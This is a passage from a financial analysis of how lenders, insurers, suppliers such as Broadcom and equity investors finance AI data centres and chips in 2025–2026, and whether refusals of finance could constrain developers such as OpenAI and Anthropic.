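Banks as a whole had plenty of money left to lend. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined American banks with at least $100 billion in assets. In late 2025, these banks had promised about $450 billion in business loans to software, energy and semiconductor companies, which had borrowed about $150 billion of it. For the average bank, the money already lent was 0.8% of total assets and 9% of Tier 1 capital.

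The promised loans to the three industries came to about 25% of Tier 1 capital. The Basel limit is also 25%, but it applies to a single company. The promises matter because companies in trouble often draw on their credit lines before they default, which would raise the banks' exposure above the 9%.

These figures are a rough guide to banks' exposure to AI. They include every borrower in the three industries, so an electricity company counts even if it has nothing to do with AI. But they leave out property loans for data centres and the money banks lend to private credit funds, which may lend it on to AI projects. The Chicago Fed does not consider large banks heavily concentrated in data-centre property, but regulators' data do not separate data-centre loans from other commercial property loans.

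Outside estimates of the property loans vary widely. The Chicago Fed cites $14.9 billion of bank lending for data centres in the year to September 2025. Mason (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, estimates that lenders committed $121.9 billion to data-centre properties in calendar 2025. He counts credit lines at their maximum size and includes the final quarter of the year, when developers signed some of the largest loans. He used software to match property records with loans, which can produce errors, but checked the mortgages above $500 million by hand.

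Mason's average loan was $1.2 billion, but the median was $40 million, so a few very large loans made up most of the total. Banks normally share loans of that size. In December 2025, for example, JPMorgan and ten other lenders provided $6.9 billion to the developer QTS. Sharing works as long as enough banks can take on more exposure to the company behind the loan, and by then many could take on little more exposure to Oracle.

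### The struggle to sell $38 billion of loans

JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG led the Vantage financing of $23.25 billion for Texas and $14.75 billion for Wisconsin. The banks put the loans together in October 2025, when investors were eager for this kind of debt. The next month, about 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion for Stack's campus in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). The four banks managing that loan, Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, were already involved in the Vantage loans.

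The same group of banks was therefore trying to sell two huge loans that depended on Oracle at about the same time, and to many of the same buyers, who had limits of their own. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times in spring 2026, reported that JPMorgan and MUFG had spent months trying to spread the Vantage loans more widely, and that some banks had tried to sell at a discount to non-bank buyers. Until a bank found a buyer, the loan counted towards its limit and reduced how much it could lend to the next project.

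Vantage described the sale as a success, saying that the banks had placed most of the debt in the fourth quarter of 2025, with more than 50 lenders taking part, and that it expected the loans to close in the second quarter of 2026. Both accounts can be true, since the last part of a loan this large may be much harder to sell than the first. AllMind AI's *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle’s $38 billion data center loan*, an automated news summary and a weak source, put the unsold remainder at less than $1 billion. Oracle said in April that all its sites for OpenAI were on schedule. The slow sale seems to have hurt the banks, and the developers who came to them next, more than it hurt Vantage.

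Oracle's finances made the limits more of a problem, because even a bank with room left under its limit might have decided not to lend more. Oracle had a lower credit rating and more debt than Microsoft or Google, it was spending more cash than it earned, and much of its future revenue depended on OpenAI, which was losing money. Between late September 2025 and late March 2026, the cost of insuring Oracle's bonds against default roughly quadrupled.

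### Blue Owl and the Michigan campus

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, the investment firm in Meta's Louisiana deal, would not finance a $10 billion, one-gigawatt campus for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. Blue Owl had been the main backer of Oracle's largest American sites.

Reports gave different reasons for a key investor's withdrawal from Oracle's Michigan data centre. Carmody (2025), in *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"*, relays a newspaper's account that talks stalled over the terms of the debt and possible delays. Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025) attributes the decision to concern about Oracle's rising debt and AI spending. Oracle's shares closed 5.4% lower, according to TechCentral.ie's *Oracle shares fall after key investor pulls out of Michigan data centre*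 (2025).

Oracle said that its developer, Related Digital, had held a competition for an equity partner and picked a firm other than Blue Owl. Related Digital called reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false." Everyone agreed that Blue Owl was out of the deal, but not on who had turned down whom. The financing later succeeded, but that doesn't show which account is right, because Related Digital might have already had another investor or quickly found one.

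That investor was Blackstone. In April 2026 Related Digital (2026) announced that it and Blackstone would provide the equity for the campus, which it now priced at $16 billion. An entity owned by their joint venture sold $14 billion of 7.5% bonds due in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks selling them. Reuters' *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (2026) reported that the bond manager PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them.

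Banks' lending limits affected how Related Digital borrowed, though they did not apply to Blue Owl, which is not a bank. Some large banks that had financed Oracle's other sites did not finance this one. Related Digital chose Bank of America to arrange the debt partly because the bank had less exposure to Oracle. The developer decided to sell bonds after seeing how slowly the other developers' construction loans were selling.

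Blue Owl's exit does not appear to have delayed the campus. In December the developer, Related Digital, promised to begin full construction in the first quarter of 2026, and it began in February. The financing closed on 30 April, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), so Related Digital started building before it had all the money. It said in April that work was on schedule.

The bonds may have left lenders with less influence than a construction loan would have, because Related Digital does not have to refinance when the building is finished. Its debt has a fixed rate until 2045, and interest on the full amount is about $1.05 billion a year.

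### Oracle raises its own money

In February 2026 Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year. About half would come from selling shares and securities that convert into shares, and the other half from a single sale of bonds. It said it expected to sell no more bonds that year.

The plan reassured the developers' lenders because it gave Oracle more cash to pay rent. But a concentration limit caps how much a lender can have at stake with one company, however safe that company looks. An insurer that bought Oracle's new bonds would therefore have had less room to lend to a data centre that Oracle rents.

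Morgan Stanley's credit analysts estimated that Oracle would need another $100 billion or more for 2027 and the first half of 2028. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a very critical essay on Oracle's finances, reports that the rating agency S&P downgraded the company in July to BBB-, one step above junk.

By the end of its first fiscal quarter in August, Oracle had $125.3 billion of borrowings. It had also signed $288 billion of data-centre leases that had yet to start, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. The same article reports that Oracle was considering leasing chips from a separate, investor-funded company, much as SpaceX does. A bank that capped its exposure to tenants would still have to count the leasing company's debt.

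### Abilene changes tenants

Lenders came closer to stopping a project at the Abilene campus than anywhere else. In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced that they might add 600 megawatts near the original site. In March 2026 they dropped the idea after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said that lenders balked at financing the expansion if Oracle was the tenant.

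The companies did not blame lenders. OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said that it considered expanding further at Abilene but chose to put the capacity in other locations. Oracle called reports about the site "false and incorrect" and said it had leased another 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* adds that winter weather had disrupted part of the cooling system. Most independent accounts mention financing, so it was probably one reason the expansion did not go ahead, but OpenAI might have turned the expansion down even if a loan had been available.

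Meta soon considered leasing the land from Crusoe, with Nvidia helping to arrange the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Microsoft took it three weeks later. O'Brien reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026) that Crusoe will build two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft beside the eight buildings it had built or was building for Oracle and OpenAI.

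Microsoft's part of the campus will have about 900 megawatts of capacity, 50% more than the expansion that Oracle and OpenAI gave up. w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026) reports that the first building should open by mid-2027. Lenders who would not finance more buildings for Oracle did not object to Microsoft, which has a much stronger credit rating.

### Did refusal remove capacity or move it?

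No lender's or investor's reluctance is known to have left any of these sites empty.

| Site | What lenders or investors did | What happened next | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin | Were slow to buy $38 billion of loans | More than 50 lenders took part; on schedule in April 2026, according to Oracle | Hindustan Times; The Decoder |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Blue Owl was reported to have withdrawn; some large banks stayed out | Financed with Blackstone's equity and $14 billion of bonds; no reported delay | Related Digital; Paul Hastings |
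| Abilene expansion, Texas | Balked at Oracle as tenant | Let to Microsoft, with a larger capacity | Hindustan Times; O'Brien |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | About 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion | Oracle later sought the right to defer payments if the site was late | Bloomberg; Bloomberg |

The refusal changed who will use the Abilene site, which matters to anyone concerned about a particular AI developer. OpenAI lost the chance to expand beside its largest campus. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI lost capacity overall, because Katti's statement does not make clear whether it added capacity at its other sites to make up for Abilene or had planned to build it there anyway.

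The effect on the industry's total capacity is also uncertain. Microsoft might have built 900 megawatts somewhere else if Abilene had not become available, in which case the refusal would have reduced the industry's capacity by the 600 megawatts that OpenAI gave up. But land with a power supply is scarce, and if every such site eventually finds a tenant, a lender that rejects one tenant mostly helps another.

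These sites also had unusual advantages, including land, power and some of the world's largest technology companies as customers. A smaller project that several banks turned down might never have appeared in the news. The four cases are therefore better evidence about attractive sites than about the buildout as a whole.

A serious delay looked possible only at the New Mexico site, where the banks had already agreed to lend. Oracle wanted to defer payments if the campus was late, so in the autumn of 2026 it issued a force majeure notice, which invokes a clause excusing a company from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them. Lenders elsewhere became more worried about contracts that let customers leave, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. One hedge fund rejected a data-centre deal because the customer could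 back out after a delay of more than three months.

### How banks make room for more loans

A bank that has reached its limit can lend again once it reduces its exposure, most simply by selling the loan. If buyers will pay only 97 cents on the dollar, a bank selling $1 billion of the loan loses $30 million, less any fees it earned for arranging it. Some banks would rather take that loss than turn away a valuable client. A bank can also commit less at the start, as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs did when they declined to underwrite Volta's chip loan.

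In a significant risk transfer, the bank keeps the loan on its books but pays investors to cover part of the possible losses. In a common version, a bank with $5 billion of loans might pay a credit fund to cover the first $500 million of losses. The bank would lose its own money only if losses exceeded that amount. The borrower keeps dealing with the same bank and may not notice the difference.

These deals usually work best when they cover many small loans, because a few defaults will not use up the investors' money, but data-centre loans are large and few. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital told the Financial Times that transfers of data-centre risk were riskier than the usual ones because there were only a handful of operators and construction could fail or cost far more than planned. Investors who share his view will want a higher return, which makes the transfer less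 worthwhile for the bank.

Credit insurance works similarly, with an insurer promising to pay if the borrower does not. In a typical deal, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, the bank insures 20% to 50% of a loan's risk and pays a premium of 50% to 70% of what it expected to earn on the insured part.

This insurance can be good business for a bank despite its price. Suppose a bank earns $20 million a year on a $1 billion loan after its own borrowing costs, and it insures 40% of the loan. The insured part earns $8 million, of which $4 million to $5.6 million goes to the insurer. The bank's total income falls by 20% to 28%, while the amount it could lose falls by 40%, provided the insurer can pay. The bank therefore earns more for each dollar still at risk, and it can use the room freed under its lending limit to make new loans.

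In October 2026, Barclays was seeking insurance on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to Duarte and Shaw (2026), in *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt*. A day later, Duarte and Baigorri (2026), in *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance*, reported that HSBC was also seeking insurance on data centre debt. If Barclays insured the typical share, insurers would take on $2 billion to $5 billion of the risk on the first $10 billion. More than 70 insurers now cover loans to large projects, compared with a handful ten years ago.

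A lending executive at a large European bank told Bloomberg that selling a loan or transferring its risk could take five months. At that pace, the bank in the earlier example, with an internal limit of $6 billion, could lend Oracle's developers at most about $14 billion a year, even if it passed on every loan in full. If it could pass on the loans in two months, it could lend $36 billion a year. So when buyers hesitate, banks lend more slowly even though their limits have not changed.

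Insurers have limits too. Months earlier, some had told the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson that they had reached, or nearly reached, the most they would cover for data centres. A bank that cannot find an insurer or a buyer has to wait for repayment before it can lend to the same company again.

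## If banks refuse, who else can lend?

Insurers, investment funds and chip suppliers can replace much of the money a bank would lend to an AI project. In June 2026 they provided most of the support for a $34.5 billion debt deal to buy chips for Anthropic. The deal is the main case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, so the plan looked hard to finance. By August 2026, Epoch could trace nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, all of it borrowed by other companies. About $15.2 billion of that debt was for five data centres.

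### The $34.5 billion chip deal

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with Broadcom. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) borrows the money, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The investment firm Apollo led the lending, together with Blackstone and several banks. An Apollo unit also put in $800 million of equity and owns the SPV, according to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. That equity is about 2% of the total, so it would absorb very little of any loss.

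The lenders pay in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral. Epoch expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. The staged payments kept some investors out, because money earns less until it is drawn, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*.

The debt comes in three tranches, which are slices with different terms and different places in the queue for repayment.

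| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Buyers | Does Broadcom back it? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Banks | Yes | Epoch AI; 董 |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes | Epoch AI; 董 |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips | No | Epoch AI; The Paypers |

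If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Suppose the SPV still owed $20 billion to the A1 and A2 investors and $4 billion to the B investors, and the racks sold for $12 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would receive all $12 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $8 billion, and the B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $22 billion instead, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B investors would recover half their money.

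Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, puts the company's maximum exposure at $29 billion. That exposure rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent, which is probably why the maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of debt Broadcom backs.

### What is the backstop worth?

The B investors receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors, partly because the A2 investors have Broadcom's backstop and partly because they get their money back first. Epoch therefore treats the gap as an upper bound on what the backstop alone is worth. The true upper bound is a little higher, because B investors paid only 98 to 99 cents for each dollar of debt and so earn somewhat more than 8.5%.

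Even the full gap in interest rates would not have cost Anthropic much. Repaying $24 billion in equal yearly payments over five years takes about $5.7 billion a year at 5.75% and $6.1 billion at 8.5%. The higher rate adds only about 8% because most of each payment on such a short loan is principal. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so it could probably have paid the extra $400 million or so a year.

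It is much less clear that investors would have lent another $30 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% or close to it. Epoch reads the B tranche as evidence that investors will take Anthropic's risk directly, which they did for 13% of the debt. Some lenders who were offered the tranche declined because Anthropic had not shown them detailed accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Borrowers normally provide such accounts. Anthropic's chips were funded anyway, so those lenders had little influence that month. They might have had more if the SPV had needed to borrow seven times as much without Broadcom's support.

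### Five data centres and Google's support

Google plays roughly the same role in financing the buildings that house the chips as Broadcom does in financing the chips. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build a data centre and leases it to the neocloud Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | Capacity for computers | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
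| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

The first four columns come from Epoch AI. The debt averages $10.6 million per megawatt, which is in the middle of Cleary Gottlieb's range for the cost of a shell, so lenders seem to be paying for most of the construction.

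The conditions on Google's support vary by site. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. This support begins only when the lease on each building begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish the work. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

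Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 notes. Epoch attributes the difference to investors' worries about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise. All of Lake Mariner's debt has Google's support, so there is no unsupported portion to compare it with and no way to tell how much the support saved.

### Does Epoch's conclusion hold?

Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI computing. It argued that investors will lend against a developer's promise to pay rent, at least if an established supplier takes part of the risk. If the first deals perform well, later ones could be larger and cheaper. Apollo (2026) announced the chip deal as the first step in a plan with Broadcom and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

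The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because lenders took a smaller risk than the $9 billion figure suggests. Epoch calls the buildout a good test partly because much of the financing came together before Anthropic's revenue jumped. But the chip deal, which made up more than two-thirds of the debt, closed in June. By then Anthropic's revenue had already grown fivefold, and the company had just raised $65 billion from investors.

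Epoch also studied only one developer. OpenAI's largest sites too have an established company, Oracle, between the developer and the lenders, but banks spent months trying to sell loans that depended on rent from Oracle. A go-between helps only while lenders can still take on more of its debt.

The best test came in October, in a much worse market, when Broadcom sought financing for Project North Star, another set of chips for Anthropic. The Business Times' *Broadcom amassing US$60 billion to fund chips for Anthropic* described a plan for $42 billion of senior debt with Broadcom's support and $18 billion of junior debt without that support. Blackstone would provide half of the junior debt. Broadcom spent nearly two months seeking the banks' share, and some banks considered pulling out as interest rates rose and AI companies ran into trouble, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt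 für Anthropic*, a German summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, then called the banks over a weekend and offered higher interest and wider guarantees.

The deal went through at $63 billion, including about $43.5 billion of senior debt, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up US$63 billion* (2026). Tan said it "validates that there is capital available," according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. The deal's size supports his claim, since it was nearly twice as large as the one in June. But the banks had used their reluctance to get better terms, much as the buyers of Volta's loan did, and none of the reported terms reduced the number of chips.

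Broadcom had good reason to give way. By May it had made $128 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for inventory, nearly all due in 2027 and 2028. If its customers could not finance their chip purchases, Broadcom might be left with unsold inventory.

The banks may have to hold the North Star debt for some time. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that they plan to sell about $22 billion of it as investment-grade bonds, but only after the chips arrive later in 2027. They have promised to limit the interest the SPV pays, so if market rates rise a lot before then, they could have to sell at a loss. Some may keep the loans, which would leave them less room for new ones. Part of the June debt was also proving hard to sell.

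A supplier's credit is also limited. Broadcom generated $10.5 billion of cash from its operations in the quarter that ended in May. At that rate, the $29 billion maximum on the first deal equals a little over eight months of cash. Covering all the senior debt in both deals would take about $72 billion, or 21 months of cash. That is an extreme case, because the chips would be worth something and Anthropic will have paid down part of the first lease before the second is fully under way.

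Broadcom would find it harder to support the 20-gigawatt plan this way. At the price of the June deal, the plan's chips would cost up to $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share each time, its guarantees would total about $580 billion, more than six times its shareholders' equity in May. They would not all be outstanding at once, but Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short period. A default would also leave Broadcom owing money on the guarantee just as it lost one of its largest customers. Lenders would therefore have to rely more on the developers for the plan to reach its full size.

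### Deals that sold during the sell-off

SpaceX raised about $44 billion for chips in November without any reported guarantee from Nvidia. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* says that investors wanted more debt than was on offer and the arrangers enlarged the deal. BlackRock, Goldman Sachs' asset-management arm and clients of the investment firm KKR made the first large commitments. A special-purpose vehicle called Saturn Funding Trust issues the securities, and UA.News puts its planned total at $40.2 billion.

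SpaceX had to offer high yields to borrow the money. TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal* lists three tranches worth about $32.1 billion, with yields between 7.66% and 8.36%. In June, investors had accepted 5.75% on the A2 notes for Anthropic's chips. Broadcom's backstop and the change in the market both contributed to the difference, but we can't tell how much each contributed from these two deals alone.

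SpaceX's deal does hint at how much Broadcom's backstop was worth, though. Its largest senior tranche yields 8.26% and its junior tranche 8.36%, and both mature in April 2033, so being repaid first was worth only a tenth of a point to SpaceX's investors. If it was worth as little to Anthropic's, nearly all of the 2.75-point gap in June came from Broadcom's backstop. But being repaid first was probably worth more to Anthropic's investors, because it matters more when a default seems more likely, and SpaceX has an investment-grade rating.

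Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, credited that rating and the company's income from rockets and satellite internet. He warned that neoclouds with little other revenue were finding it harder to raise money, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*.

CoreWeave, one such neocloud, got around the problem by borrowing against Meta's promise to pay. In early December it completed a six-year, $4.35 billion loan while its unsecured bonds yielded more than 15%. An SPV owes the debt, which is secured by Nvidia chips that CoreWeave will use to serve Meta from a data centre in Dalton, Georgia. The banks first offered the loan at 3.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, and the banks cut the spread to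 3 points, according to 世界新聞網's *需求強 CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*.

CoreWeave's earlier chip loans show how much the customer matters:

| Month in 2026 | Amount | Customers behind the loan | Points above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | One large AI company | 2.25 |
| May | $3.1 billion | Two companies rated below investment grade | 4.5 |
| August | $2.6 billion | Several, on contracts averaging three years | 5.5 |
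| December | $4.35 billion | Meta | 3.0 |

The figures for the first three loans come from CoreWeave. The March and December loans both had investment-grade ratings, and the floating-rate part of the March loan cost only 0.75 points less than the December loan. The May loan, for weaker customers, came just two months after the March loan but cost 2.25 points more. So even investors who thought CoreWeave might fail were willing to finance chips for Meta. A neocloud in this position has a strong incentive to build for the hyperscalers first, and an AI developer with a weaker rating may have to wait or find its own guarantor.

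Each time CoreWeave moves a good contract into an SPV, it leaves less for the holders of its unsecured bonds, who may then demand an even higher yield. CoreWeave can still buy chips for Meta, but it will have trouble paying for anything it can't finance through an SPV.

### What the alternatives charge

The cheapest replacement for a bank loan is a hyperscaler's own cash or bonds. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed $125 billion of orders, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom With Its Record-Breaking Bond Sale*. Those orders came before the borrowing of 2026, so Meta could not count on the same demand again.

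| Source of money | Example | Price | What the lender relies on | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own bonds | Meta, 2025 | About 5.5% | Everything Meta earns | Mint |
| Bond managers | Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana campus, 2025 | 6.58% | Meta's rent and guarantee | Mint |
| Insurers | Anthropic's A2 notes, June 2026 | 5.75% | Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's backstop | Epoch AI; 董 |
| Private credit without a supplier's backstop | Anthropic's B notes, June 2026 | 8.5% | Anthropic's rent and the chips | Epoch AI |
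| Investment firms and their clients | SpaceX's chips, November 2026 | 7.66% to 8.36% | SpaceX's rent and the chips | TechRadar; CNA |

The rates come from different months and cover loans of different lengths, so small differences between them mean little. The two Meta rates are the easiest to compare. Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* reports that the Hyperion joint venture sold $27 billion of bonds, of which PIMCO bought $18 billion. The bonds' rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher than Meta's own, which adds roughly $290 million a year in interest. Meta accepted the extra cost to keep the debt off its balance sheet. It can end the lease every four years, but if it does and the site sells for too little, it has to cover the investors' shortfall.

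Suppliers that finance their customers usually profit from sales instead of interest. TechRepublic's *Musk’s xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (2025) reports that Nvidia put nearly $2 billion of equity into a $20 billion vehicle that would buy its chips and lease them to xAI. In August 2026 Nvidia formed a partnership with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI, partly to help customers buy its chips. A supplier can also lend directly. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Reportedly Lines Up $60B AI Chip Financing As Anthropic Expands Compute* relays a Reuters report, based on Anthropic's prospectus, that Broadcom had agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. Banks were then arranging the same amount of senior debt for North Star, so the two sums may be the same money.

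State investment funds have mostly bought shares in AI companies and data-centre ventures, as Abu Dhabi's MGX did in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. None of the lead lenders in the deals above is a state fund, so those deals provide no state-fund interest rate for comparison. A state fund could still replace a bank if its government cared more about gaining access to AI than about the return on the loan.

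### Banks behind the private lenders

Banks lend to many of the institutions that would take their place. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth*, three economists at the Bank for International Settlements wrote in March 2026 that private credit funds and insurers were financing AI projects through off-balance-sheet vehicles, and that banks were providing funding lines to those vehicles. They warned that trouble could spread through these links, for example if a vehicle could not refinance its debt.

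The Anthropic deals show how hard it is to leave banks out at this scale. Banks bought the $6 billion A1 tranche in June, and in October they arranged the senior debt that made up 69% of North Star. Blackstone's large commitment would have paid for only about a seventh of the chips.

A private credit fund may lend money it borrows from banks as well as money from its investors. Suppose a fund has $10 billion from its investors and a $10 billion credit line from a bank. If the bank cancels the line, the fund can lend only half as much. Pension funds, and insurers that lend their policyholders' premiums, depend much less on banks.

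A bank might sensibly refuse to lend to a data centre but still lend to a fund that finances it, because the fund has many other loans and its investors lose their money before the bank does. In the example, the fund's loans would have to lose half their value before the bank lost anything. A bank that wanted to stop a project, not just protect itself, would therefore have to restrict what the fund could do with its money.

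## Could equity investors stop an AI developer?

Shareholders can't pull their money out of a company the way lenders can by refusing to renew a loan when it comes due. A shareholder who loses confidence can sell the shares to someone else, but the company keeps the money it raised by issuing them. Equity investors therefore have power over a developer only when it needs to sell more shares. A profitable company may never need to, while one that spends more than it earns has to keep finding buyers.

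In late 2026 OpenAI was losing several billion dollars a month. Anthropic was close to breaking even and had just raised more than $100 billion.

### What the two companies earn and spend

Most of the figures for OpenAI, a private company, come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with OpenAI's finances. The company's cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash it takes in, was about 80% higher than it had forecast. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, adds Financial Times figures for OpenAI's losses. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027.

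OpenAI has also had trouble selling shares. It raised $122 billion in the spring, but when it sought another $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, too few investors were interested. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) reports that the company cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had raised only about $15 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), which also relays Financial Times reporting.

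Anthropic's figures are more reliable because many come from its prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The value of the notes rose with Anthropic's valuation, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic paid out no cash.

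Alongside its November listing, Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale of shares to other companies, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives the dates by which Anthropic must pay for computing power. Those commitments total more than $900 billion, above earlier estimates of roughly $800 billion.

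| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (press report) | About $17 billion (press report) | Dina; Tom's Hardware |
| Operating loss, third quarter | About $13.5 billion (press report) | $567 million (press report) | Dina |
| Cash flow | Burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (unnamed people) | About $2.6 billion coming in from operations in the third quarter (press report) | The Information; Tom's Hardware |
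| Cash and short-term investments | More than $100 billion at the end of September (no source given) | $131.7 billion at the end of June (company) | Tom's Hardware; Mint |
| Computing commitments | $300 billion to Oracle alone (press report) | Over $70 billion within 12 months, over $450 billion by 2030, another $450 billion by 2045 (company) | Hindustan Times; Business Today |
| Stock market listing | Planned for the first half of 2027 (press report) | November 2026 | TechCentral.ie; Head Topics |

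### How long would the cash last?

OpenAI could probably last until the autumn of 2028 without selling more shares or borrowing, if its own forecasts are right. It had at least $100 billion at the end of September and received another $10 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank in October. If it burns $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, it will end 2027 with $55 billion. Dina describes a July presentation in which OpenAI forecast a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, $55 billion would last a little over ten months.

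That estimate depends heavily on revenue. If revenue only doubled in 2027, to $70 billion, and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion that year and run out of money in the spring of 2028. If revenue did not grow at all, the money would be gone by about November 2027. In practice, spending would fall somewhat in both cases, because fewer customers need less computing power. But the July forecast may be too low for later years, since OpenAI's spending has risen so much since then. The $15 billion from the current round would add about three months at the 2028 rate.

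If investors refused to fund OpenAI, management would almost certainly cut spending before the cash ran out, so the refusal would slow the company before stopping it. How much OpenAI could cut depends on its contracts. TechCentral.ie reports that critics question its "non-binding spending commitments". If OpenAI can drop some of these commitments, its cash will last longer, but the companies building data centres for it will have less committed revenue to show their lenders.

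Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Together, its cash and investments in June, the $79.4 billion from its listing, and the $26 billion from the private sale come to about $237 billion. It could pay for its computing power until early 2029 even if it earned nothing, assuming that the $70 billion due within a year is part of the $450 billion due by 2030.

Anthropic also has revenue, which was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. In the first half of the year, marketing and payments to sales partners took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. If revenue stayed at $81 billion and those costs kept the same share, about $66 billion a year would be left, or roughly $273 billion by the end of 2030. That money and its cash would give Anthropic about $510 billion to pay the $450 billion it owes for computing power. The remaining $60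 billion would have to cover staff and everything else for four years, which would be tight but perhaps possible.

Anthropic would need investors again if its revenue fell or it wanted much more computing power than it has already ordered. Its revenue could fall quickly because most of it comes from businesses that pay only for what they use (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026).

### SoftBank's borrowed stake

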